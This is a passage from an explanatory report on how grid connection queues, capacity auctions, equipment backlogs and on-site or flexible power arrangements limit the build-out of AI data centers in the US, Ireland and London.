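European hubs ran into the same problem earlier. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that housing projects in three west London boroughs, Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow, might have to wait until as late as 2035 for a grid connection. Data centers had clustered there to be near the fiber-optic cables along the M4 motorway, and they had reserved much of the capacity left on the local grid. They had followed the rules and applied first, and because the queue treated all applicants alike, it could not give housing priority.

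Ireland protected other electricity users by turning data centers away. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to the national statistics office, and many of them are around Dublin. In early 2022 EirGrid, the grid operator, indicated that it did not expect to connect new ones in the Dublin area until about 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections on the condition that data centers provide generation or batteries to match their demand.

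Both cities are small compared with the American build-out, but they show that a first-come queue does not settle which users matter most. Someone eventually has to choose, and in Dublin that meant data center developers could not, for years, buy a place in the queue at any price.

### Charging more to join, and studying projects together

The simplest reform is to charge more for applications. SPP charges large loads a nonrefundable $10,000 fee, plus a $100,000 deposit for studies and $200,000 more if the project needs a detailed electrical simulation. MISO proposed a nonrefundable $250,000 fee in November 2026, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

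These sums will deter a landowner hoping to resell a place in line, but will do little to deter an AI company. MISO's fee is less than a thousandth of one percent of the cost of a 1 GW site. If six months' delay costs $3.5 billion, a second application with a one-in-a-thousand chance of avoiding that delay is worth $3.5 million on average. MISO's plan would also make customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause even if they never build the site, which is a stronger deterrent. Many grids also require developers to disclose duplicate applications, which helps planners avoid counting the same data center more than once.

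Cluster studies are meant to reduce restudies. Engineers simulate a group of projects together and divide the cost of shared upgrades among those that benefit. In the earlier example, the two developers would split the cost of the third line from the start. One project's withdrawal is also less disruptive in a group of fifty than in a chain where each result depends on the one before. But a large enough withdrawal can still force a restudy of the group, and every project has to wait for the slowest part of the analysis. Grid operators have used cluster studies mainly for power plants, but Texas was finishing a version for large loads in mid-2026.

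Changing a queue is also slow. FERC approved PJM's new process for power plants in November 2022, but PJM had to clear enough of its old backlog before it could begin the switch in July 2023 (PJM, 2025). PJM announced 811 applications in April 2026, almost three and a half years after the approval. Works in Progress says that backlogs have kept growing despite clusters and deposits.

### Fast tracks, the Texas approach and auctions

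Several operators now let selected projects go ahead of the rest. In June 2026 FERC accepted a temporary fast track at PJM for large power plants, limited to ten requests a year. FERC (2026) describes it as a response to PJM's urgent need for capacity. SPP has a fast process for plants that will serve one particular large load and are no more than two substations away from it. These processes can be fast because they admit few projects, so they can't do much for the hundreds left out. The operator also has to choose which projects to admit, usually by scoring them, and it knows less than the developers do about which ones are likely to get their permits.

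Texas lets a power plant join the grid before the utility has finished all the upgrades that would let it run at every hour, a practice called "connect and manage." During the hours when the lines are full, ERCOT orders the plant to produce less. This is a large part of why projects get through the Texas queue faster than any other queue in the country.

All the organized US grids offer power plants a similar option, but developers outside Texas ask for full service for 87 percent of the capacity they propose. They have good reason to, because most other grids pay plants to be available when demand is high, and a plant that may have to switch off at the peak doesn't qualify. Texas has no such payments and instead lets electricity prices rise very high in a shortage. If another region copied the connection rule without the pricing, few developers might use it. The practice also doesn't add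 the missing lines, and a data center that wants the equivalent has to accept cuts to its own supply.

An article in Works in Progress goes further and proposes auctioning places. In the simplest version, the operator would run several small, fast study groups a year, and developers in the ordinary annual group could bid to join one. Developers who know that their site has angry neighbors or an endangered bird would bid less, so the order of the queue would reflect information that no scoring system can capture. The article compares this with tradable fishing quotas, which stopped crews from racing to catch a whole season's fish in a few days.

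The argument for auctioning grid connections is fairly strong for power plants, which compete in the same market, so a high bid is some evidence of a useful project. The argument is weaker for large loads. Each day of delay costs the developer of a 1 GW AI site about $19 million, and few factories, let alone housing projects, could match a bid based on that cost. In the current market, the next free connection would often go to an AI company. Some people would consider that efficient, but home builders in west London would probably disagree. An auction also wouldn't add grid capacity unless operators spent the proceeds on new lines.

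Kahrl and Frick (2026), in *Speed to Power*, list 41 possible ways to connect large loads faster, including clusters and disclosure rules. They think utilities could adopt the simpler ones within a year or two, and that the hardest are those where federal and state authority overlap.

### The federal proceeding of 2025 and 2026

The US government tried to settle some of these questions with a national rule. On October 23, 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. In the proposal, the Secretary asked whether customers who agreed to curtailment (temporary cuts in their supply) could have their studies done within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. The Energy Department wanted a final rule by April 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples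 With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025).

FERC missed that date. On June 18, 2026, it instead issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority: PJM, MISO, SPP and those for California, New York and New England. FERC said the regions differed too much for a single solution. It told each operator to justify its existing tariff (the published terms on which it provides service) or propose a better one. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it had no clear rules for large loads. It suggested defining these as new customers of 50 MW or more connected at high voltage.

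This was less than the Trump administration had wanted, Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). The orders themselves did not change any tariff, the law firm Foley notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

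The operators originally had 60 days to answer, but FERC extended the deadline to November. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, 2026. PJM wants to study a large load and the power plants meant to supply it in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Gayed puts one year at about half the time PJM takes now. MISO had already told FERC in July that it planned to study loads and their generation at the same time, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

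In early December, FERC had not yet ruled on the November filings, so the proceeding had changed little for a developer applying that month. The rules already in force came from separate cases. FERC approved SPP's study process for large loads in January 2026. In June it accepted an SPP service that gives these customers power for up to seven years while they wait for full service, though their supply can be cut during that time. PJM also had to write terms for data centers built next to power plants.

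Even if FERC approves everything, the reforms will leave out Texas, which has by far the longest list of large loads but whose main grid is largely outside FERC's authority, and the parts of the Southeast and West where utilities run their own grids without a regional operator. FERC also told PJM to protect existing commercial arrangements, so developers with signed agreements may see little difference. And a faster study shortens only the first part of the wait. The two developers in Santa Clara already had agreements with their utility but lacked the $450 million of new equipment.

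## Why new power plants and equipment arrive slowly

A finished connection only gives access to the grid's power plants, which still have to meet everyone's demand in the peak hours. Much of their rated capacity does not count toward meeting that demand. Solar panels produce nothing before dawn in January, and some gas plants fail in winter storms because they cannot get fuel. Grid operators therefore assign each plant an accredited capacity, which is the share of its rated capacity that they expect plants of its type to provide when the system is most strained.

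CSIS's 2025 analysis, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, applies PJM's credits to all US power plants. Their rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but their accredited capacity had stagnated and may even have fallen. Much of the growth was wind and solar, which receive far lower credits than the coal plants they replaced. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity at peak demand. The method is rough, since solar deserves more credit in regions where the grid is most strained on summer afternoons.

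### Two decades of flat demand

Few people noticed the stagnation because US electricity consumption had barely grown since 2007. Its growth had been slowing since the 1970s.

According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), owners closed about 54 GW of power plants in PJM's region between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of the whole New York grid. Many were old coal units, and efficient gas plants replaced them. This was sensible while demand was flat, but it used up the region's surplus just before January 2024, when PJM's forecasters tripled their usual estimate of demand growth.

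Utilities also "got out of practice" at building after about 25 years of little growth, according to Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies (Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). The country once built much faster, with developers adding more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or 44 GW a year. This was roughly the boom that Lovins cites as a warning. After it ended, turbine makers had little reason to keep factories large enough to supply that many plants.

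### Gas turbines

Utilities want gas plants again because no other new source adds as much accredited capacity as quickly at as many kinds of site. Builders can put up the plant itself in as little as a year, but they have to wait for turbines, which come mainly from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

GE Vernova (2025) reported that its gas turbine orders and reservations rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025. The company said they reached 83 GW by the end of that year. By July 2026 they were at 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026). Jaffe (2026) reported backlogs of 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW of large turbines at Mitsubishi. The three backlogs total 220 GW for customers worldwide, which is as much as the United States alone installed in 2001–2005. Data center developers that install turbines on site depend on the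 same factories.

The backlog somewhat overstates firm demand because it includes reservations, which hold a place on the production line but are less firm than orders. Still, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the quarter in which it signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. At that rate it would need almost ten years to work through its 116 GW backlog. Its 2031 delivery dates imply that it expects to roughly double its output. By October 2025 it had added hundreds of factory workers and new machines, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. But the backlog has grown faster than production capacity. In 2025 CSIS found that manufacturers' order books extended past 2028, and about a year later GE Vernova's reached 2031.

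### Solar with batteries, reactors and old coal plants

Developers can build solar farms quickly, and they installed a record 30 GW in the United States in 2024. Batteries can store midday output for the evening, but a battery that lasts a few hours is little help in a cold spell of several days. This limit matters more each year in PJM, where winter peaks often come around dawn and forecasters expect them to grow faster than summer peaks. Local opposition is another obstacle. PJM cites a finding by Columbia University's Sabin Center that at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects fail while developers are seeking approval for a site.

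Nuclear plants receive the highest credit but can add little capacity before 2030. In 2025 CSIS counted three closed reactors that owners might restart: Palisades in Michigan (800 MW, then due back as early as that October), Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW, due in 2028) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW, undecided). Other closed reactors are too far into dismantling to restart. Upgrades at working plants could add about 3 GW more, but they are expensive. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, budgeted $800 million for 135 MW, or $5.9 million per megawatt. Several companies hope to finish the first new-generation small reactors around 2030, but CSIS doesn't expect them to contribute significantly until the mid-2030s.

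The quickest option is to keep old coal plants open. In 2023 analysts expected owners to close 70 to 100 GW of the country's 188 GW of coal capacity by 2035, and many utilities have since postponed those closures. Postponement lets new plants serve new customers instead of replacing old ones, but it adds no supply. About 70 percent of the fleet is at least 40 years old, so the closures will probably be concentrated in the 2030s. High prices have not prevented closures everywhere. Coal's contribution to PJM's latest auction fell by 2.9 GW, mainly because owners retired plants or converted them to gas.

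| Option | Credit at the peak | Rated capacity needed for 1 GW of credit | Lead time | Cost | Expected in the US by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 78% | 1.3 GW | Turbines ordered now from GE Vernova arrive in 2031 | Well above PJM's capped capacity price | 30 GW, perhaps over 70 GW |
| Solar | 13%, more with batteries | 7.7 GW | Short once a site has permits and a connection | Very cheap to run | About 150 GW over five years at the 2024 pace |
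| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | 95% | 1.1 GW | Two to three years for a restart | $5.9 million per MW in one upgrade | About 5 GW at most |
| New reactors | 95% | 1.1 GW | First small ones around 2030 | Unproven | Very little |
| Coal plants kept open | 84% | 1.2 GW | None | Rising maintenance bills | No new supply |

The new gas, solar and nuclear plants in the table would add about 48 GW of accredited capacity by 2030 using the lower gas figure, or about 79 GW using the higher one. CSIS quotes an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 80 GW of data centers could open in the country in the same period. The comparison leaves out batteries and wind, which would add supply, and coal closures and other new customers, which would reduce the supply left for data centers. Even so, it suggests that there would be enough capacity for the planned data centers only if nearly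 every gas project under discussion gets its turbines on time.

### Transformers and switchgear

All of these plants also need transformers and switchgear, the heavy breakers and switches that cut off a faulty line, as do new data centers and the substations that serve them. A developer can avoid the turbine queue by choosing solar, but will still have to wait for transformers and switchgear, whatever the plant's fuel.

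GE Vernova's backlog of electrical equipment grew by $6.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, to about $26 billion. Hyperscale data centers ordered $900 million of this equipment in those nine months, up from $600 million in all of 2024. Some of the backlog's growth may reflect higher prices rather than more machines. The company also agreed to take over the transformer maker Prolec GE, but the purchase does not in itself increase the supply of transformers. In the third quarter of 2026, orders across all of GE Vernova's businesses rose 96 percent, to $29.3 billion, according to a German financial report, *GE Vernova* (2026). Skilled workers are also scarce, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

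### How a capacity auction works

In some states the utility decides how many power plants to build, and its customers pay for them. PJM relies mostly on an auction. It forecasts the highest demand in a future year (June to May) and adds a reserve so that supply should fall short no more than once in ten years. Power plant owners then offer to be available that year at a price per megawatt of accredited capacity per day. Large customers who agree to cut their use on request can also make offers. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and everyone it accepts receives the same price, set by the last megawatt it needs. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

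A small example shows why the price can jump. Suppose a region needs 110 MW. Owners offer 80 MW at $50 per megawatt-day, 30 MW at $150 and 10 MW at $300. The price is $150, and the region pays $16,500 a day. Then a data center raises the need to 120 MW. Now the region needs the $300 plants, all the others get $300 too, and the bill is $36,000. Demand rose by 9 percent and the cost more than doubled. If another data center came, there would be nothing left to buy at any price. (PJM's real rules are gentler, because it buys somewhat less when prices are high.)

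PJM has been on the steep part of that curve since July 2024. The price for the previous year was $28.92. The table combines figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Auction held | For the year starting June | Price per MW-day | Total | Reserve margin (target) | Shortfall | Share of cost the monitor attributes to data centers |
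|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | None | $9.3 billion |
| July 2025 | 2026 | $329.17, the cap | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | None | $7.3 billion |
| December 2025 | 2027 | $333.44, the cap | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,517 MW | $6.5 billion |
| July 2026 | 2028 | $325.00, the cap | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW | $6.3 billion |

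According to the American Public Power Association, the July 2025 auction met the target with only 139 MW to spare. The next auction was the first in which the region as a whole fell short. A shortfall means running the grid with smaller reserves and more risk, but PJM (2026) says it does not necessarily mean blackouts.

The monitor estimates the data centers' share by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without their existing and forecast demand. RTO Insider reported $9.3 billion for the first auction, and Howland (2026) reported $6.3 billion for the latest in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Across all four auctions, data centers account for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, according to BTW Media. Data centers have kept growing, but the yearly amount has fallen because PJM has capped the price since 2025, under a deal that Utility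 Dive traces to Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion, and the same method would attribute nearly $20 billion of that to data centers.

Some analysts blame PJM as much as the data centers. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to set its reserves, and in *Full of Cold Air* they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells access to the rebuilt model. Still, PJM raised its reserve target from 18.6 to 20 percent between the second auction and the third, which accounts for about a quarter of the latest gap in the reserve margin.

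### Would higher prices bring plants sooner?

PJM argues that the obstacles are now physical. About 57 GW of proposed plants have finished its studies and have signed or been offered grid connection agreements, but many are still waiting for local permits or equipment. The auctions seem to support this. After prices rose more than tenfold, the July 2026 auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, less than the previous auction. At $325 a megawatt-day, they will earn about $62 million of the auction's $16.4 billion, and nearly all the rest will go to existing plants.

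Removing the price cap would have done little to close the gap in that auction. Owners offered 1,277 MW at prices above the cap, which was less than a fifth of the gap. PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, and that was too little time to order a large turbine and have it running.

But PJM has a reason to favor this explanation, since critics blame its slow queue for the shortage. As evidence, it points out that developers have abandoned 24 GW of projects with signed agreements since 2020, more than half of it gas. For much of that time, though, its auctions paid $50 per megawatt-day or less, so developers who dropped gas plants may simply have expected to lose money.

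Even $325 may be too little. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than that. The auction also guarantees the price for only one year, while investors in a power plant need income for decades. New Jersey's utility regulator found in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) that uncertainty about data center demand and PJM's next reforms was deterring investors. Independent power producers, who would gain from higher prices, say they have proposed tens of gigawatts since mid-2024 and blame the delay on slow permits and grid connections.

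AI developers could easily afford to pay more than the capped price. Without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been about $555 per megawatt-day. The difference for 1 GW of capacity is $84 million a year, which a delayed 1 GW AI site loses in less than five days. But an ordinary auction charges every household the same price as AI developers, so removing the cap would have added $13.3 billion to the total bill.

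In response, PJM plans a separate "backstop" purchase, with contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. The large loads that create the need would pay for it. Buying all 6,831 MW at the maximum price would cost about $1.4 billion a year. PJM had planned to take bids in September 2026 but postponed when FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). It now plans to take them in March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

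Both explanations seem right, but for different years. Turbine manufacturers have already sold most of what they can make until about 2030, so a higher bid before then mainly moves a turbine from one buyer to another. Getting that turbine can still matter a great deal to a single AI company or country. After 2030, higher prices and longer contracts should bring more power plants, as the boom of 2001–2005 suggests, if manufacturers believe the demand will last.

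They have some reason to doubt it. In autumn 2026 utilities in PJM lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the backstop purchase might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Most of the shortfall could thus disappear without new power plants. The market monitor and state consumer advocates then asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, arguing that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

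## How developers get power without waiting for the grid

Developers who cannot wait for new lines and power plants can generate their own electricity, accept a connection that the utility may cut when demand is high, or split one computing job among several sites with spare power. All of these add costs or risks, but a large AI site can lose millions of dollars for each day it waits.

### On-site gas in Memphis

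SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at first, enough for about 6,000 H100s. Works in Progress reports that xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for more grid power. Building a power plant at a data center to supply it directly is called on-site generation.

Grid power arrived slowly. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Memphis utility, MLGW, still had to build a substation, at xAI's expense, to deliver the first 150 MW. MLGW could not say when, or whether, it would supply another 150 MW that xAI wanted. The new substation eventually added 142 MW to the original 8 MW, according to MLGW. xAI then began removing turbines but planned to keep about half of the operating ones until a second substation was ready, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural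 Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. xAI also installed 150 MW of batteries to supply power during outages and reduce its demand when the grid was strained.

xAI could move this fast because the county let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days without an air permit. As many as 35 ran for months without pollution controls, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and the group Young, Gifted & Green appealed, arguing that the temporary turbines had operated illegally and that the county should have delayed the new permit. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on December 15, 2025, Tri-State Defender reported. It helped xAI that the temporary turbines were gone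 by then. The groups' lawyers complained that the board had never considered the merits.

By then xAI was using the same method on a larger scale for Colossus 2. According to MLGW (2025), xAI had discussed anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW of grid power with the utility but had not made a final request as of May 2025. It put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators told it that turbines on trailers would not need permits if each stayed less than 12 months. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that by July 2026 the state counted 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), published that month, put the number at 59. At 1,775 MW, the turbines could supply roughly all the power Colossus 2 needed in November.

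The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, when it knew of 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. The complaint (NAACP, 2026) alleges that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, probably more than any other industrial source in the Memphis area. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2 would threaten national security, but the court refused. On October 30 a federal judge also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines are not exempt from air permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). According to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, the Environmental Protection Agency had already ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

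Less than two weeks after the court's decision, Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company may therefore lose the dispute over its temporary turbines only after they have generated most of the power it needed from them.

The possible fines are also modest for a company of this size. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or at most $3.4 million a day if a court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation. Leaving 495 MW of finished data center without power would cost about $9.5 million a day, by the earlier estimate for a 1 GW site. An order to install pollution controls or shut the turbines down would be a more serious threat. The neighbors live with a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little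 to muffle.

### Going off the grid altogether

Colossus began with turbines and later moved to grid power. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) studied data centers that never connect to the grid. They modeled a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. For each location, they estimated the site's hourly demand, including cooling, and designed the cheapest power system that would meet it in full for at least 99 percent of hours.

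They compared an ordinary grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup generators, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. One solar version distributes alternating current (AC), as most data centers do, and the other uses direct current (DC) throughout. Panels and batteries supply DC and chips run on it, so the all-DC version avoids some of the conversion equipment and losses. Its electricity is 18 percent cheaper on average than the AC version's, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

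On energy cost alone, the grid usually wins. Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing that the site could have done while it waited for power:

**speed-adjusted cost = (cost of building and running the power system + value of computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered**

They discounted future costs and electricity at 7 percent a year and valued each lost GPU-hour at $2.40, the market price for renting an H100. This changed the ranking:

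| Option | Assumed wait for power | Locations where it costs least | Same, if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-DC solar with batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| AC solar with batteries | 2 years | Almost none | None |
| Off-grid gas | 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 15% | 9% |

If grid power cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour at the study's West Texas site, all-DC solar would have to open about a year before the grid connection to justify its higher cost. Solar power costs 27 cents there, a premium of 21 cents. The study values a saving of 6.2 cents at this site at $570 million over the life of the system, so the premium comes to about $1.9 billion. A year of the site's computing is worth $2.1 billion at the rental price. This estimate fits the study's result for East Texas and Georgia, where the grid is the better choice because power costs less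 than 6 cents and a connection takes three years.

The cost of solar power at a site depends more on the worst five days of sunlight than on the total over a year. The study compares a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same annual sunlight. Solar power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site, because the California site needs far more panels and batteries to get through its worst stretch.

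The 85 percent figure depends heavily on the price of a GPU-hour. For each option, the calculation includes the cost of 100,000 GPUs sitting idle until power arrives, which can take five years. A developer who can postpone its chip order loses much less. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61. If the real loss were $1.20, half the $2.40 rental price, the grid would beat solar in at least half of the locations. Newkirk and colleagues argue that $2.40 is a floor for most AI firms, since a company that got less value from its chips could rent them out. That argument is good for chips a company already owns but weaker for chips it hasn't ordered.

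The study also assumes that developers can easily get the hundreds or thousands of acres that solar at this scale requires. Some of the safety equipment for large DC systems is not yet on the market. The study bases its estimate of the wait for a grid connection on how long power plants have waited, which may differ from the wait for data centers. It leaves out xAI's approach of bringing in portable turbines while waiting for a permanent supply. Portable turbines can be ready sooner than a two-year solar project, but Newkirk and colleagues expect continued building to use up the supply of rental turbines.

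### Accepting cuts in return for an earlier connection

A flexible connection lets a data center join the grid before the utility has finished every upgrade, provided the site cuts its grid use when the grid is strained. The developer agrees to this curtailment in a contract, though laws can also impose it. During a cut, the site can slow its computing, run on batteries or start its backup generators. Works in Progress describes a trilemma in which a data center cannot be large, open quickly and have guaranteed grid power all at once.

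*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a study by Duke University's Nicholas Institute, is the best-known estimate of what this could achieve. It treats the demand each part of the grid was built to meet as a ceiling. It adds a constant new load to every hour and calculates how much of that load would have to switch off to stay under the ceiling. A larger new load would exceed the ceiling more often, so the amount the grid can take depends on how much curtailment the new customers will accept.

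*Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs article (Long and Lee, 2025), reports that the Duke study found room for 76 GW of new load if the new sites gave up 0.25 percent of their power over the year, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimated combined demand of all the world's AI data centers in late 2026. The cuts would last 1.7 to 2.5 hours on average, and the sites could keep at least half of their load in 88 percent of the affected hours.

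Works in Progress describes the 0.25 percent as 22 hours of disconnection a year, but that is right only if every cut is complete. Most cuts are partial, so they must cover more hours, at least 39 on these figures. A site that can reduce its power smoothly loses the same amount of computing whether the cuts are complete or partial, but one that has to shut down completely for every partial cut loses more.

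The Duke estimate covers whole regions. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes the limits of individual transmission lines. It places three data centers on a standard test network and calculates how large they could be if the network had to supply them in every hour of a year. With inflexible demand, the limit was 4,635 MW. Postponing batch work, which no user is waiting for, raised the limit by 21 percent, and sending users' requests to a different site raised it by 5 percent. Doing both raised it by 34 percent, to 6,232 MW, without any new lines.

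In this model the data centers still finish all their work, which makes the result more attractive than simply disconnecting them. But postponed work needs idle chips later. A training run that uses every chip for three months leaves none idle for catching up, so a pause makes it finish later. The gain would also differ on a real network with other bottlenecks.

### Half a percent of every year, or one year sooner

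The 100,000 GPUs at the 131 MW site from the off-grid study would rent for $240,000 an hour at the $2.40 rental price. Suppose the utility offers the developer a choice between full power in three years and power in two years with curtailment of 0.5 percent a year.

Half a percent of a year is 44 hours, and losing them costs $10.5 million. In a harsher case, each cut would take away half the site's power for two hours, but the operator would stop all computing and need another hour to restart, so the site would lose about 130 hours a year.

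| | Hours of computing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Opening one year earlier, with 0.5% curtailment | 8,716 gained, once | $2.1 billion |
| Curtailment, simple case | 44 lost each year | $10.5 million |
| Curtailment, harsh case | About 130 lost each year | $32 million |

In the harsh case, opening earlier pays for 66 years of cuts. A developer who would otherwise have ordered its chips a year later gains only the extra year's profit. If that profit were a quarter of the rental price, it would still be about $520 million, enough to pay for 16 years of cuts in the harsh case. Another estimate gives a similar result. Gaffney quotes the research firm Cleanview's estimate that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would make the extra year worth $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion.

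It may even be cheaper to stop computing than to run on batteries. Works in Progress cites a cost of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, or $170 million for this site. If their only benefit were avoiding lost computing, the batteries would take 5 to 16 years to pay for themselves. They make more sense if the site serves customers who cannot wait, or if they also protect it from blackouts.

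This assumes that the contract caps the interruptions. If the utility may interrupt supply at any time for several years, neither the developer nor its lenders can fill in the bottom two rows of the table.

### Why operators and utilities hesitate

Even with these numbers, many operators dislike the idea. Data center owners have traditionally competed on reliability. The most common grade of facility allows only 1.6 hours of downtime a year and the lowest grade about 29, so 44 hours without backup would fail both. An owner who has promised a tenant constant power cannot accept cuts on the tenant's behalf. A company that already has guaranteed power would lose $10.5 million a year by accepting cuts and would not open any sooner, so flexible connections appeal mainly to developers who are still waiting for a grid connection.

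Long and Lee argue that AI companies need less reliability than these grades suggest. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and resume it later. They can also send users' requests to a distant data center. A signal takes about 0.17 seconds to get from New York to Tokyo, which adds little to the wait for an answer that takes 20 seconds to generate. But rerouting works only if the distant site has spare chips, which companies short of computing may not have. Newkirk and colleagues offer better evidence that AI sites can tolerate interruptions. They found no location where the extra computing alone would justify raising the reliability of an off-grid solar system from 99 to 99.9 percent. A site at 99 percent can fall short of full power for 88 hours a year, twice as many as in the example.

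Local networks are a harder problem. The 300 MW campus described earlier shares two 500 MW lines with neighbors who use up to 400 MW, and the area has to keep running if one line fails. If the utility wants to be safe at every moment, the campus has to reduce its power whenever the neighbors use more than 200 MW, which could be thousands of hours a year instead of 44. If the campus instead promised to drop up to 200 MW as soon as a line failed, it could run at full power almost all the time. But the utility would then have to trust the data center's equipment to respond within moments, and a blackout would be likely if it didn't.

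Utilities have reason to be nervous about sudden changes of this size. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2024 a single fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 1.5 GW of data centers to disconnect within seconds, without being asked to, which left the grid with far more generation than it needed. Even ordinary training can change a site's demand by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second, which strains nearby lines and transformers even when the region has spare capacity.

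Existing power plants would also have to generate much more electricity. If 76 GW of new load ran almost all year, it would use about 660 TWh, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. Plants would have to run much harder in spring and autumn, when many normally shut down for maintenance. The Duke figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on what flexibility could make possible than as capacity developers can sign up for now. Individual sites can benefit long before the country gets near that limit.

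### Training one model at many sites

A developer can also divide a training run among sites that each have a manageable grid connection. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Epoch AI, October 2025), Sevilla and Troynikov describe a design for a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The sites would average about 830 MW each, less than the largest campuses had by late 2026. By comparison, a single 10 GW campus would add load equal to 6 percent of PJM's peak demand, or 39 percent of New England's, according to Bashir and colleagues.

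The difficulty is keeping the sites synchronized. In a common arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. At regular intervals, the sites combine their changes so they all continue from the same version. If a model has 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes, a full set of changes is 10 terabytes. Sending it one way over a connection that carries 10 terabits per second takes 8 seconds.

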